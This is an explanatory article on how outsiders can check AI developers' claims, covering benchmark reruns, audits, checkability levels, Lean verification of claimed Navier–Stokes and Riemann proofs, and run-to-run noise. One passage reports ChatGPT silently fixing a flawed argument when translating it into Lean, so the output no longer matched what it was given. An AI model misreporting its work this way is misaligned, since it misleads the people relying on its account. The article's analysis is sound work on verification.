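# Third-party verification of AI claims: can anyone check a result, whichever lab built the model?

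## What does it mean for a claim about an AI model to be checkable by anyone?

Third-party verification of AI claims means that someone who is neither the developer nor its customer checks what the developer says about its systems. Developers make such claims with nearly every release, including test scores, safety findings, scientific or mathematical results that a system produced, and sometimes the cost of training. Buyers, regulators and other researchers then act on these claims. An outsider can test some of them in an afternoon with a laptop, but testing others requires material that only the company has, so outsiders can only decide how far to trust the company.

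### What a single score leaves out

Take an invented claim: "model X solves 80% of test Y."

A model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers set during training, and the code that runs them. The developer can share the weights or keep them private. If others can download them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with large enough computers can run it, even if the training data stay secret. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only through a hosted service, if one exists. Their program sends a question over an API (application programming interface) to machines they do not control and receives an answer.

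Test Y is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is the share of tasks that X gets right. The harness is the software around the model during the test. It supplies the prompts and the tools the model may use, manages memory on long tasks, sets a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and includes the grader that marks answers right or wrong. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, describes the harness as a "measurement contract" and argues that it now determines what a score means.

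So "80%" is short for a much longer sentence. Consider an outside skeptic: a person with no tie to the developer and no special permission from it, who doubts the claim and wants to test it. The skeptic would need:

- The exact version of X. Developers change hosted models and the software around them, sometimes under the same name.
- A way to run X, which means either the weights and the hardware or an account with a service that accepts the skeptic as a customer.
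- The tasks in Y and the answer key.
- The harness with all its settings. Even for GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, different software libraries use different prompts and temperatures (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words), according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.
- The computer on which the tasks run, if X has to write and execute programs. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic noticed that a momentary spike in memory use can kill a task that would otherwise have succeeded. They then ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six resource configurations to measure the effect.
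- The counting rule. A developer can let X answer once, or let it answer many times and submit the majority's answer, which tends to score higher.
- The number of tasks. If Y has only 50, one more correct answer moves the score by two points.
- X's training data, or at least a reliable statement about whether they contained Y's questions or answers. This is contamination, and it can turn a test of skill into a test of memory.
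- A list of the runs and tests that the developer carried out and did not publish.

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organization Epoch AI, sorts the choices behind a run into benchmark setup and model access, and points out that the freedom at each stage makes any two scores hard to compare. The last two items on the list above are a different obstacle, because no rerun can supply them. Someone could reproduce the 80% exactly and still not know whether X had seen the answers, or whether the developer had tried twelve benchmarks and advertised the best result.

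Standards for reporting all this are new. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge." It took comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents, which are models that use tools and work through long tasks in many steps. Many of the document's practices apply to agents too, but skeptics have the most to check in these tests because they raise further questions about the software that steers the agent and the sealed environment in which it works.

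### Four ways of backing the number

The company itself usually reports the 80% figure first. Even if its report is careful and honest, it shows at most that the company's team can get its own result again, which ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, the computing society's scheme for labeling papers, calls repeatability.

In a reproduction, someone else runs the same test on the same model to see whether the same result appears. In a replication, someone tests the same claim with new questions, code or methods. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes nearly the same distinction for every field, where reproducing a result means using the original data and code, and replicating it means collecting new data. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the computing society had used the two words the other way round and swapped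 them to match the rest of science. A "replicated" badge on a paper from before mid-May 2020 therefore means what "reproduced" means now.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure point to different faults. If the skeptic reruns Y and gets 65%, then some item on the list differs between the two runs, or somebody made a mistake or misreported the result. If the rerun gives 80% but a fresh set of equally hard questions gives 65%, the published number was correct, but most readers were probably wrong to conclude from it that X is good at this sort of problem, and contamination becomes a plausible explanation. The National Academies caution that a failed replication does not by itself show that anything went wrong. Chance, a real difference between the two studies and error can all produce one, and telling them apart takes time and money.

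An audit examines a developer's claims and practices using non-public information, so it can check things that a rerun cannot. An auditor checking the 80% result could search the training data for Y's questions and count the discarded runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most advanced developers need audits because public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Several of its authors work at organizations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the conclusion. Their argument still holds, because only an insider can supply two of the items on the list above. Unlike a rerun, however, an audit requires the public to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also concede that access to non-public information usually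 comes through one-off contracts, under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### The same standard whoever makes the claim

The classic view, from the American sociologist Robert Merton, is that a claim needs the same evidence whether it comes from a famous laboratory or a rival country. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists treat as binding. Under one of them, universalism, scientists judge truth-claims, "whatever their source," by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, namely whether the claim agrees with observation and with confirmed knowledge. The claimant's race, nationality, religion, class and personal qualities do not count. Merton was writing during the war against Nazi Germany, which sorted physics into Aryan and non-Aryan, and he remarked that a Nuremberg decree cannot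 invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method for making ammonia.

Universalism allows people to consider a developer's record. If a company has misreported scores before, that is evidence about its next score, and the same record would count against any other company. The norm rules out trusting a claim more or less merely because of the company or country it comes from.

Organized skepticism, another of Merton's four norms, asks scientists to suspend judgment until they have examined a belief by empirical and logical criteria. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because results are public and testable, so fellow experts police one another. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are unusually honest. He expected experts to abuse their authority where this policing fails, such as when they face a lay public that cannot tell sound claims from spurious ones.

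Much of the evidence about AI models is private property, which is in tension with the norm that scientists share their findings. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm, and he noted that the norm clashes with patent law, quoting a US court that an inventor may withhold a discovery from the public. AI companies are in a similar position to that inventor, and they also argue, often reasonably, that publishing some details would help criminals. Merton's norms have never described ordinary scientific practice very exactly. Hillmert's review of the social sciences, *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, concludes that researchers have not fully put his principles into practice, though recognition of them has grown. The norms are still about the best starting point for deciding what to demand of AI developers, mainly because they apply regardless of who the developer is.

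### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020) was an early and thorough statement of this problem in AI. It grew out of a 2019 workshop and had 59 authors from companies, universities and policy institutes. More than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organizations kept to them. The report noted that airline passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions around flying, not aircraft makers' publicity about safety. It asked AI developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as statements precise enough to be false. Evidence and arguments must be able to show how likely such a claim is to be true, but they need not amount to mathematical proof.

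The report proposed ten mechanisms under three headings.

- The institutional ones are third-party auditing, red-team exercises (in which people play the attacker to find flaws), bounties for outsiders who discover bias or safety problems, and the sharing of information about incidents.
- The software ones are audit trails that record how developers built and used a system, interpretability research into why a model behaves as it does, and techniques that protect private data during training and use.
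- The hardware ones are secure chips that can vouch for what runs on them, exact measurement of the computing power that a project consumed, and public funding of computing power for academics.

Brundage and colleagues included government funding of computing power for academics in their list of ways to verify AI claims because some checks need more hardware than academics have. An academic can cheaply send questions to a hosted model, but running a local copy could reveal problems that remote testing misses, and large models need more hardware than most universities own. They argued that only governments could reliably close this gap, because corporate donations of computing time depend on the donor's finances.

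OpenAI, where two of the five lead authors worked, said at the time that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. Progress on the first has been modest. Nearly six years later, the 2026 auditing paper, which has the same lead author, found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products.

### Three meanings of "equally"

The 2020 report framed its problem as four questions that a user, a regulator, an academic and a competing developer might ask. These people differ in what they are allowed to see and what resources they have, so "everyone can check it equally" could mean that they all apply the same standard of proof, have the same access, or have the same practical means to check. A claim can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

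**The same standard for every developer** means that the test conditions and the burden of proof do not depend on which company built the model. Epoch AI aims for this in the benchmarks it runs itself, using consistent, documented settings across models. Even if X is tested this way, the skeptic may not have equal access to it, for example because its developer refuses accounts to people in the skeptic's country.

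**The same access for every checker** means that everyone who asks gets the same model, tasks and documents. Even then, some checkers may lack the hardware to run the check. If X's developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, but X needs a room full of specialized chips, a doctoral student cannot run the check that a well-funded company can.

**The same practical means** covers money, hardware, skill and time. Suppose X runs on an ordinary laptop and Y is free, so almost anybody could repeat the test. Even when means and access are equal, a government purchasing office might apply different standards, accepting the 80% on a domestic company's word but demanding an independent rerun from a foreign one.

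Different people would have to fix the inequalities in standards, access and resources. Whoever judges the claims can start applying the same standard to everyone tomorrow, at little cost. Developers, and sometimes governments, decide who gets access. Giving checkers equal resources requires somebody to pay every year for hardware that gets more expensive as models grow.

### Four levels of checkability

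It helps to sort claims by who is in a position to check them.

1. **Anyone can check the claim from what the developer published.** "Model X found the two prime factors of this 200-digit number" is of this kind. The reader multiplies the two factors and compares, without needing X or trusting its developer. (Testing that the factors are prime is also quick.) This confirms the factors. It does not confirm that X found them without human help, which is a separate claim and much harder to check.
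2. **Anyone who can pay for or host a rerun can check it.** The 80% belongs here if Y is public and X is either downloadable or on sale through an API. Epoch AI made such a check on GPQA, testing statistically whether developers' self-reported scores departed from its own. For the top models it tested, none did significantly. That is reassuring about those scores, though a test of this type can miss small exaggerations, and the models were a curated selection.
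3. **Only parties that the developer or a government chooses can check it.** An example is "with its safeguards removed, X gives a novice no useful help in making a pathogen." The check requires a version of X that is not on sale and questions that nobody should publish. Government testers such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do work of this type, as do embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab.
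4. **Only the developer can check it.** "Training X cost $50 million" is normally in this position, because the invoices, the failed runs and the usage logs all stay in the company. Brundage and colleagues noted a further difficulty in 2020: without a common standard for measuring computing power, even a willing developer could not report its use in a form comparable with anyone else's.

A claim's level can change. If the owners of Y keep its questions secret, the 80% claim moves from level 2 to level 3. If the developer uses X only in-house and gives no outsider access, it moves to level 4. An audit of the invoices would bring the training cost claim up to level 3. Developers therefore largely choose how checkable their claims are when they decide what to release.

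The levels rank claims by how many people can check them, not by how good the check is. A competent team inside a lab may learn far more than a careless outsider with an API account. Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale for the depth of an audit in 2026, the AI Assurance Levels, which run from AAL-1, the best of current practice, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible. All four describe what a chosen auditor can establish, so even a perfect AAL-4 audit would leave the claim at level 3 of checkability, because outside skeptics would still have to rely on the auditor's conclusion.

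Checkable claims also tend to be narrow. The 2020 report acknowledged that performance on a particular safety metric is easier to verify than overall safety, which is what the public wants to know about. It recommended a method used in nuclear power and aviation, where engineers split a broad claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence and an argument. "X is safe to release" might be split into claims about a public test score (level 2), a pathogen study (level 3) and the company's internal security, which only the company can confirm. A skeptic could rerun the public test but would have to take the other two claims on trust.

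## Which results can be checked without trusting whoever produced them?

Some results, like the prime factors of a large number, carry their own evidence and so belong at level 1.

A counterexample is often the easiest result to check. An eighteenth-century conjecture by Leonhard Euler implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this without trusting the person or program that found the numbers.

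Anyone can check a program by running it on a public test. If a company says its model wrote a faster sorting program, a skeptic can download the program, run it and time it. This shows how the program behaves on the test's inputs, though it might still fail on others. A proof covers every case, but somebody has to follow the argument, which can take experts months in research mathematics. A proof checker is software that can do this checking instead.

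### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for software to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses a small theorem as an example: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, roughly as `(x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1`. This reads: for any real number x that is at least −1, the expression is at least 0. More advanced statements need definitions, which come from a shared library or from the author's own files.
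2. A person or a program writes the proof. Here the useful fact is that the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 in this range. The author usually writes short commands, such as one that expands both sides of an equation and compares them.
3. Lean turns these commands into a complete proof object, which contains every logical step.
4. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, tests each step against a fixed set of rules. It works out which statement the object proves and compares that with the statement from the first step. If a step breaks a rule or the two statements differ, the kernel rejects the proof.
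5. The reader asks Lean for a list of the assumptions behind the proof, using the command `#print axioms`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, and uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formal proof of an older theorem about fluids, reports only those. The list would also expose any extra axiom that an author had slipped in, or a "sorry", the placeholder for a step that nobody has proved yet.

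A proof assistant's kernel receives only the statement and the proof object, so it gives the same result on the same file whether a professor, a rival company or a language model wrote it. This is about as close to Merton's universalism as any real procedure gets. Formal checking suits language models well because they produce many plausible but wrong arguments. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, have models write formal proofs for this reason.

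A skeptic still has to trust the kernel's code, but it is public, and programmers have written independent checkers that can verify the same proof. A Lean file can run its own code while it compiles, so a dishonest author might try to tamper with what the reader sees. A tool called Comparator guards against this. The reader supplies a trusted copy of the statement, and Comparator tests whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a small company's blog, describes this kind of check for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. A skeptic then needs to read only the formal statements instead of a 249-page document.

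The reader does have to read those statements, because Lean cannot tell whether a formal statement means what a press release says it means.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under them. Clay listed four alternatives, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. Under A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force have no smooth solution for all time. (A and C concern unbounded space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically.)

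On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had proved statements C and D of the problem. About 10,000 copies of the model, working in parallel, took 88 hours to find the proof. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's released flagship, took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

A breakdown under an applied force meets Clay's terms because alternatives C and D include a force, although The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned this. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public repository with the Lean code, describes the two theorems in the same terms. A skeptic can compare the code with *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, in which Google DeepMind, a competitor, has written all four alternatives in Lean.

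This comparison matters because the Navier–Stokes problem is easy to state wrongly. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, includes a log of its errors. In April 2026 the maintainers closed a loophole that could make their Navier–Stokes statement vacuous, or true only because its conditions described nothing. In June they removed a version that joined alternatives with "or". Anyone can prove "A or C" by logic alone, because either some smooth start and force lead to breakdown, which is C, or none do, in which case unforced flows stay smooth too, which is A. A model could have proved that version and passed every check without solving the real problem. Earlier, in January, members of the Lean community (2026) had examined a person's claim to have solved Navier–Stokes, and one of them, Tomas Skrivan, thought the formal statement behind it was wrong.

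The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Anyone can check the proof, but *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that by September 20 no outsider seemed to have announced the full check, which means compiling the code on a clean machine, auditing its imports and axioms, and confirming that the statements are Clay's C and D. Two days later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct but had learned little from the 166-page manuscript, which Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "is not written for humans."

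### When the code and the paper prove different things

The manuscript has a further problem. On October 6 Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean proof does not match it.

Their small theorem shows how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1, so the argument fails. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean correctly accepted it, because the theorem is true, but this did not confirm the original argument.

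According to Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper, controlling m derivatives of an output function (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on) requires m + 4 derivatives of the input function. The closest Lean theorems require m + 5, so they prove something weaker. A later estimate of the fluid's pressure also differs between the paper and the Lean version, in both its formula and its method of proof.

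These gaps do not cast doubt on the main theorem, because the kernel checked every Lean step, including the weaker lemmas. But they mean that nobody has machine-checked the paper's own lemmas, so a mathematician who borrows Lemma 8.6 for other work should check it by hand first. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

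Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop. But people can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as this team did.

Skeptics can check OpenAI's next large result, although they cannot yet read the written proof. On October 26, OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. This is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code corresponds to the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. The committee published the code, which is about a million lines long,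 but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand". Their opinion on whether the code matches the problem is useful, but other physicists do not have to rely on it because the code is public.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, a case OpenAI's proof had not covered. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified the Riemann proof. Three days later, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming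 that either formal statement matches the original problem. Both reports could be true if the specialists had only run the code. The Navier–Stokes proof also depends on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released, so outsiders could not fully check it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed results on well-known open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central question about the limits of efficient algorithms) and a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis.

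OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is publishing Lean versions of "many" of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. The other main results have prose proofs, which only specialists can judge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said of ten earlier research problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review."

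Corrections began within a day. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, as cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company revised 14 more to fix proofs, hypotheses and citations. That left 719 manuscripts. The quick public correction is encouraging, but OpenAI missed a sign error before release and has probably missed others, and few people have time to read hundreds of dense papers to find them.

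A skeptic should also discount the statement in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the results were confirmed by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI set up in September. The group said that its part in the release is not a validation, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

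### Failed attempts and old answers

Failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is valid, but they matter when judging how good a model is at solving open problems. In August OpenAI said that each of its ten results had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If nine attempts in ten had failed, each solved problem would have cost about $20,000, including the failed attempts.

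OpenAI was more open in October. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The real success rate could be higher or lower than the 9% obtained by dividing 372 families by 4,000, because OpenAI published only results that it judged significant, some families may answer more than one problem, and more than half of the main results lack a formal proof. OpenAI also chose the problems, and outsiders cannot count the attempts for themselves.

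Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, a secondary account, GPT-5 had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation." On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and their solutions may well be correct, but the claim of discovery was false.

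Anyone with access to a library can test a claim that a result is new. Finding the result in one earlier paper refutes the claim, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove it, because someone may have solved the problem in an obscure journal decades ago.

### How much the model did

Readers can mark a model's answers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, just as they would a student's. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said his organization could not validate the methods, including the computing power used, "or whether there was any human involvement." Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* adds that models often write several solutions and submit the best one, which human contestants cannot do. Marking the submitted solution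 does not reveal how many others the company discarded. The same doubts apply to the perfect scores that companies claimed for the 2026 olympiad.

In September 2026, people disagreed over how much Claude had contributed to the discovery of an enzyme. Other laboratories can test whether the enzyme works, but their experiments will not show whose idea led to its discovery.

By OpenAI's own account, its agents had human help with Navier–Stokes. Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems, showed them a solution to a related problem, and passed useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

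Where the ideas came from is harder to settle. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued directions taken from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work before its release. It also said it was unlikely, but could not be ruled out, that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models. Outsiders cannot test either statement because the training data and usage logs belong to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that researchers therefore have to decide whether they can safely use a lab's tools on unpublished discoveries.

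OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every one of the October manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Engadget reports, but it did not publish the prompts. The advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose the prompts, the model and the computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat the single-prompt claim as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

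Releasing the model would have limited value because the proofs are now online. A version trained after October 2026 may have them in its training data, and a model with internet access could look them up. A fair rerun needs the original version and prompts, with no access to the published answers. Cryptographic proofs of a model's run might one day show which model produced an output, but they would not reveal what the staff had discussed beforehand.

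In a fuller account of his Riemann proof, Alpöge wrote that he had chosen the approach and that Claude had then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He works for the company that makes Claude, and readers have only his word for how he and the model divided the work. But anyone can check the theorem itself by compiling the code and reading the statement at the top. The same announcement can therefore contain a level 1 claim that the result is true and a level 4 claim that the model produced it unaided.

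## How closely do two honest runs of the same test agree?

Lean's kernel returns the same result every time it checks the same file, but benchmark scores are less stable. A skeptic who reruns a public test will usually get a slightly different score from the developer's, even if both worked carefully and honestly. The skeptic therefore has to know how large a gap is normal before treating it as evidence of a mistake or a false claim.

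### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. Suppose a model gets 77% of them right in one run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of chance behind such a number. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently when somebody asks it again. Data noise arises because the test's writers could have chosen 198 other questions, just as suitable, on which the model would have done a little better or worse. Their variances add up:

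total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Each of the 198 answers scores 1 or 0. With an average of 0.77, the variance of a single score is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average, is √(0.177/198), or about 3.0 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the average falls within 1.96 standard errors, or about six points, of its long-run value.

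Those 3.0 points include both kinds of noise. To split them, the skeptic needs to know how steady the model's answers are. Assume that the model always gets 67% of the questions right, always gets 13% wrong, and answers the other 20% as if tossing a coin. Its average is still 77%, but only the coin-flip questions can change the score on a rerun. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the prediction variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the standard error from unstable answers is √(0.05/198), about 1.6 points. The remaining variance of 0.127 comes from the choice of questions and gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. (These make 3.0 together, not 4.1, because variances add and standard errors are their square roots.)

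A comparison of two runs involves the luck of both, which multiplies the standard error by √2.

| Comparison | Standard error of each result | Gap that chance exceeds only 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same 198 questions, one run each | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Same 198 questions, each result an average of eight runs | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Two different sets of 198 questions, one run each | 3.0 points | 8.3 points |

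If the developer reports 77% and the skeptic gets 74% on the same questions, the difference needs no explanation, but a result of 70% would need one.

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. That six-point gap is larger than 4.4 points, but it separates the highest and lowest of several results, which are generally further apart than a random pair. If the model in the example took the test six times, its best and worst scores would differ by more than 6.4 points about one time in twenty. Gpt-oss's answers may also vary more between runs than the example assumes. Epoch AI judged the differences not statistically significant and saw about as much variation without changing the implementation, so these scores don't establish that one prompt is better than another.

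Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the scores. Averaging removes most of the prediction noise but none of the data noise, so eight runs reduce the total standard error in the example only from 3.0 to 2.6 points. Reducing the error much further requires more questions, and halving the data noise takes four times as many.

Which noise matters depends on the claim. For "the model scores 77% on this test," only prediction noise matters, because the questions are fixed. For the broader claim that "the model answers 77% of graduate-level science questions," data noise matters too. This is the difference between reproduction and replication, and published error bars often don't make it clear. Wang, a researcher at Meta, criticizes the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper because they reflect only the variation between reruns. Such intervals are too narrow for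 a claim about ability.

Comparing two models is easier if both answered the same questions, because similar models tend to get the same ones wrong. Comparing their results question by question cancels some of the noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% would need to differ by about 11 points for a statistically significant result without this pairing, and by about 8 points with it. Averaging over many runs as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing requires the result for each question, so outsiders can't do it if a developer publishes only a percentage. Wang's measurements all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and may not carry over to other kinds of test, such as one of how often a model flatters its users.

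### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Removing the randomness from a language model's word choice often fails to eliminate prediction noise. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, yet the same prompt often still produces different text. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, explains why: "Temperature 0 fixes the sampling rule, not the arithmetic."

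Computers round the results of addition, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Most language models run in 16-bit formats such as BF16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1 after rounding.

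A model performs an enormous number of these additions for every token, and the chips split them up differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process at once. The effect on each probability is tiny, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but with the same prompt in another configuration gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers used different words at that point, and everything after it could differ too. Models that reason at length before answering are especially likely to diverge, because they write thousands of tokens and their leading candidates are often close.

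Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores. They ran four small open-weight models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes (how many requests the chips handle together). For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on AIME'24, a high-school mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the configurations. The contest has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. When the researchers switched to FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding, the variation nearly vanished on both tests.

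Someone who runs a model locally can keep the chips and batch size constant, but a customer of a hosted service cannot. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in hosted models to changing server load, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. When more customers send requests, the server groups them into larger batches, which changes the order of the arithmetic. The company sent one request 1,000 times to a large open-weight model and got 80 different outputs, according to the software blog msuiche. All 80 were identical for the first 102 tokens.

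Providers could prevent this variation between runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, that always gives the same output for the same input. The slowdown is about 34%, compared with about 62% for the method it built on. Few companies will accept that slowdown for all their customers, but they could reasonably offer this version to people checking a claim.

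Some hosted models do not offer temperature zero. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) had to test OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at a temperature of 1.0, the lowest the API then accepted for that model. A seed, the number that starts a random sequence, should make random choices repeatable, but it is unreliable on hosted services. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), researchers re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four comparisons produced the same output. All 34 comparisons matched on a server the researchers controlled. The sample is very small, and the host may have ignored the seed.

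*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends combining temperature zero with fixed seeds, the codes some providers use to identify their system's configuration, and an archive of the raw outputs. The archive is probably the most useful of these to a skeptic. If the developer publishes every answer the model gave, anyone can regrade them, even if nobody can make the model produce them again.

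### How often do hosted models repeat themselves?

In the preprint *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues sent the same prompts repeatedly to eight models at temperature zero. According to the abstract, in the 4,104 experiments, models behind an API reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, while local models did so 95.6% of the time.

The study's design limits what anyone can conclude from these figures. The researchers asked for short summaries of well-known machine-learning abstracts, or for a few facts extracted from them, rather than running a benchmark. They counted a match only if the texts were identical, so a summary with one changed word failed. By the preprint's own measure of similarity, the differing outputs nearly always meant the same thing.

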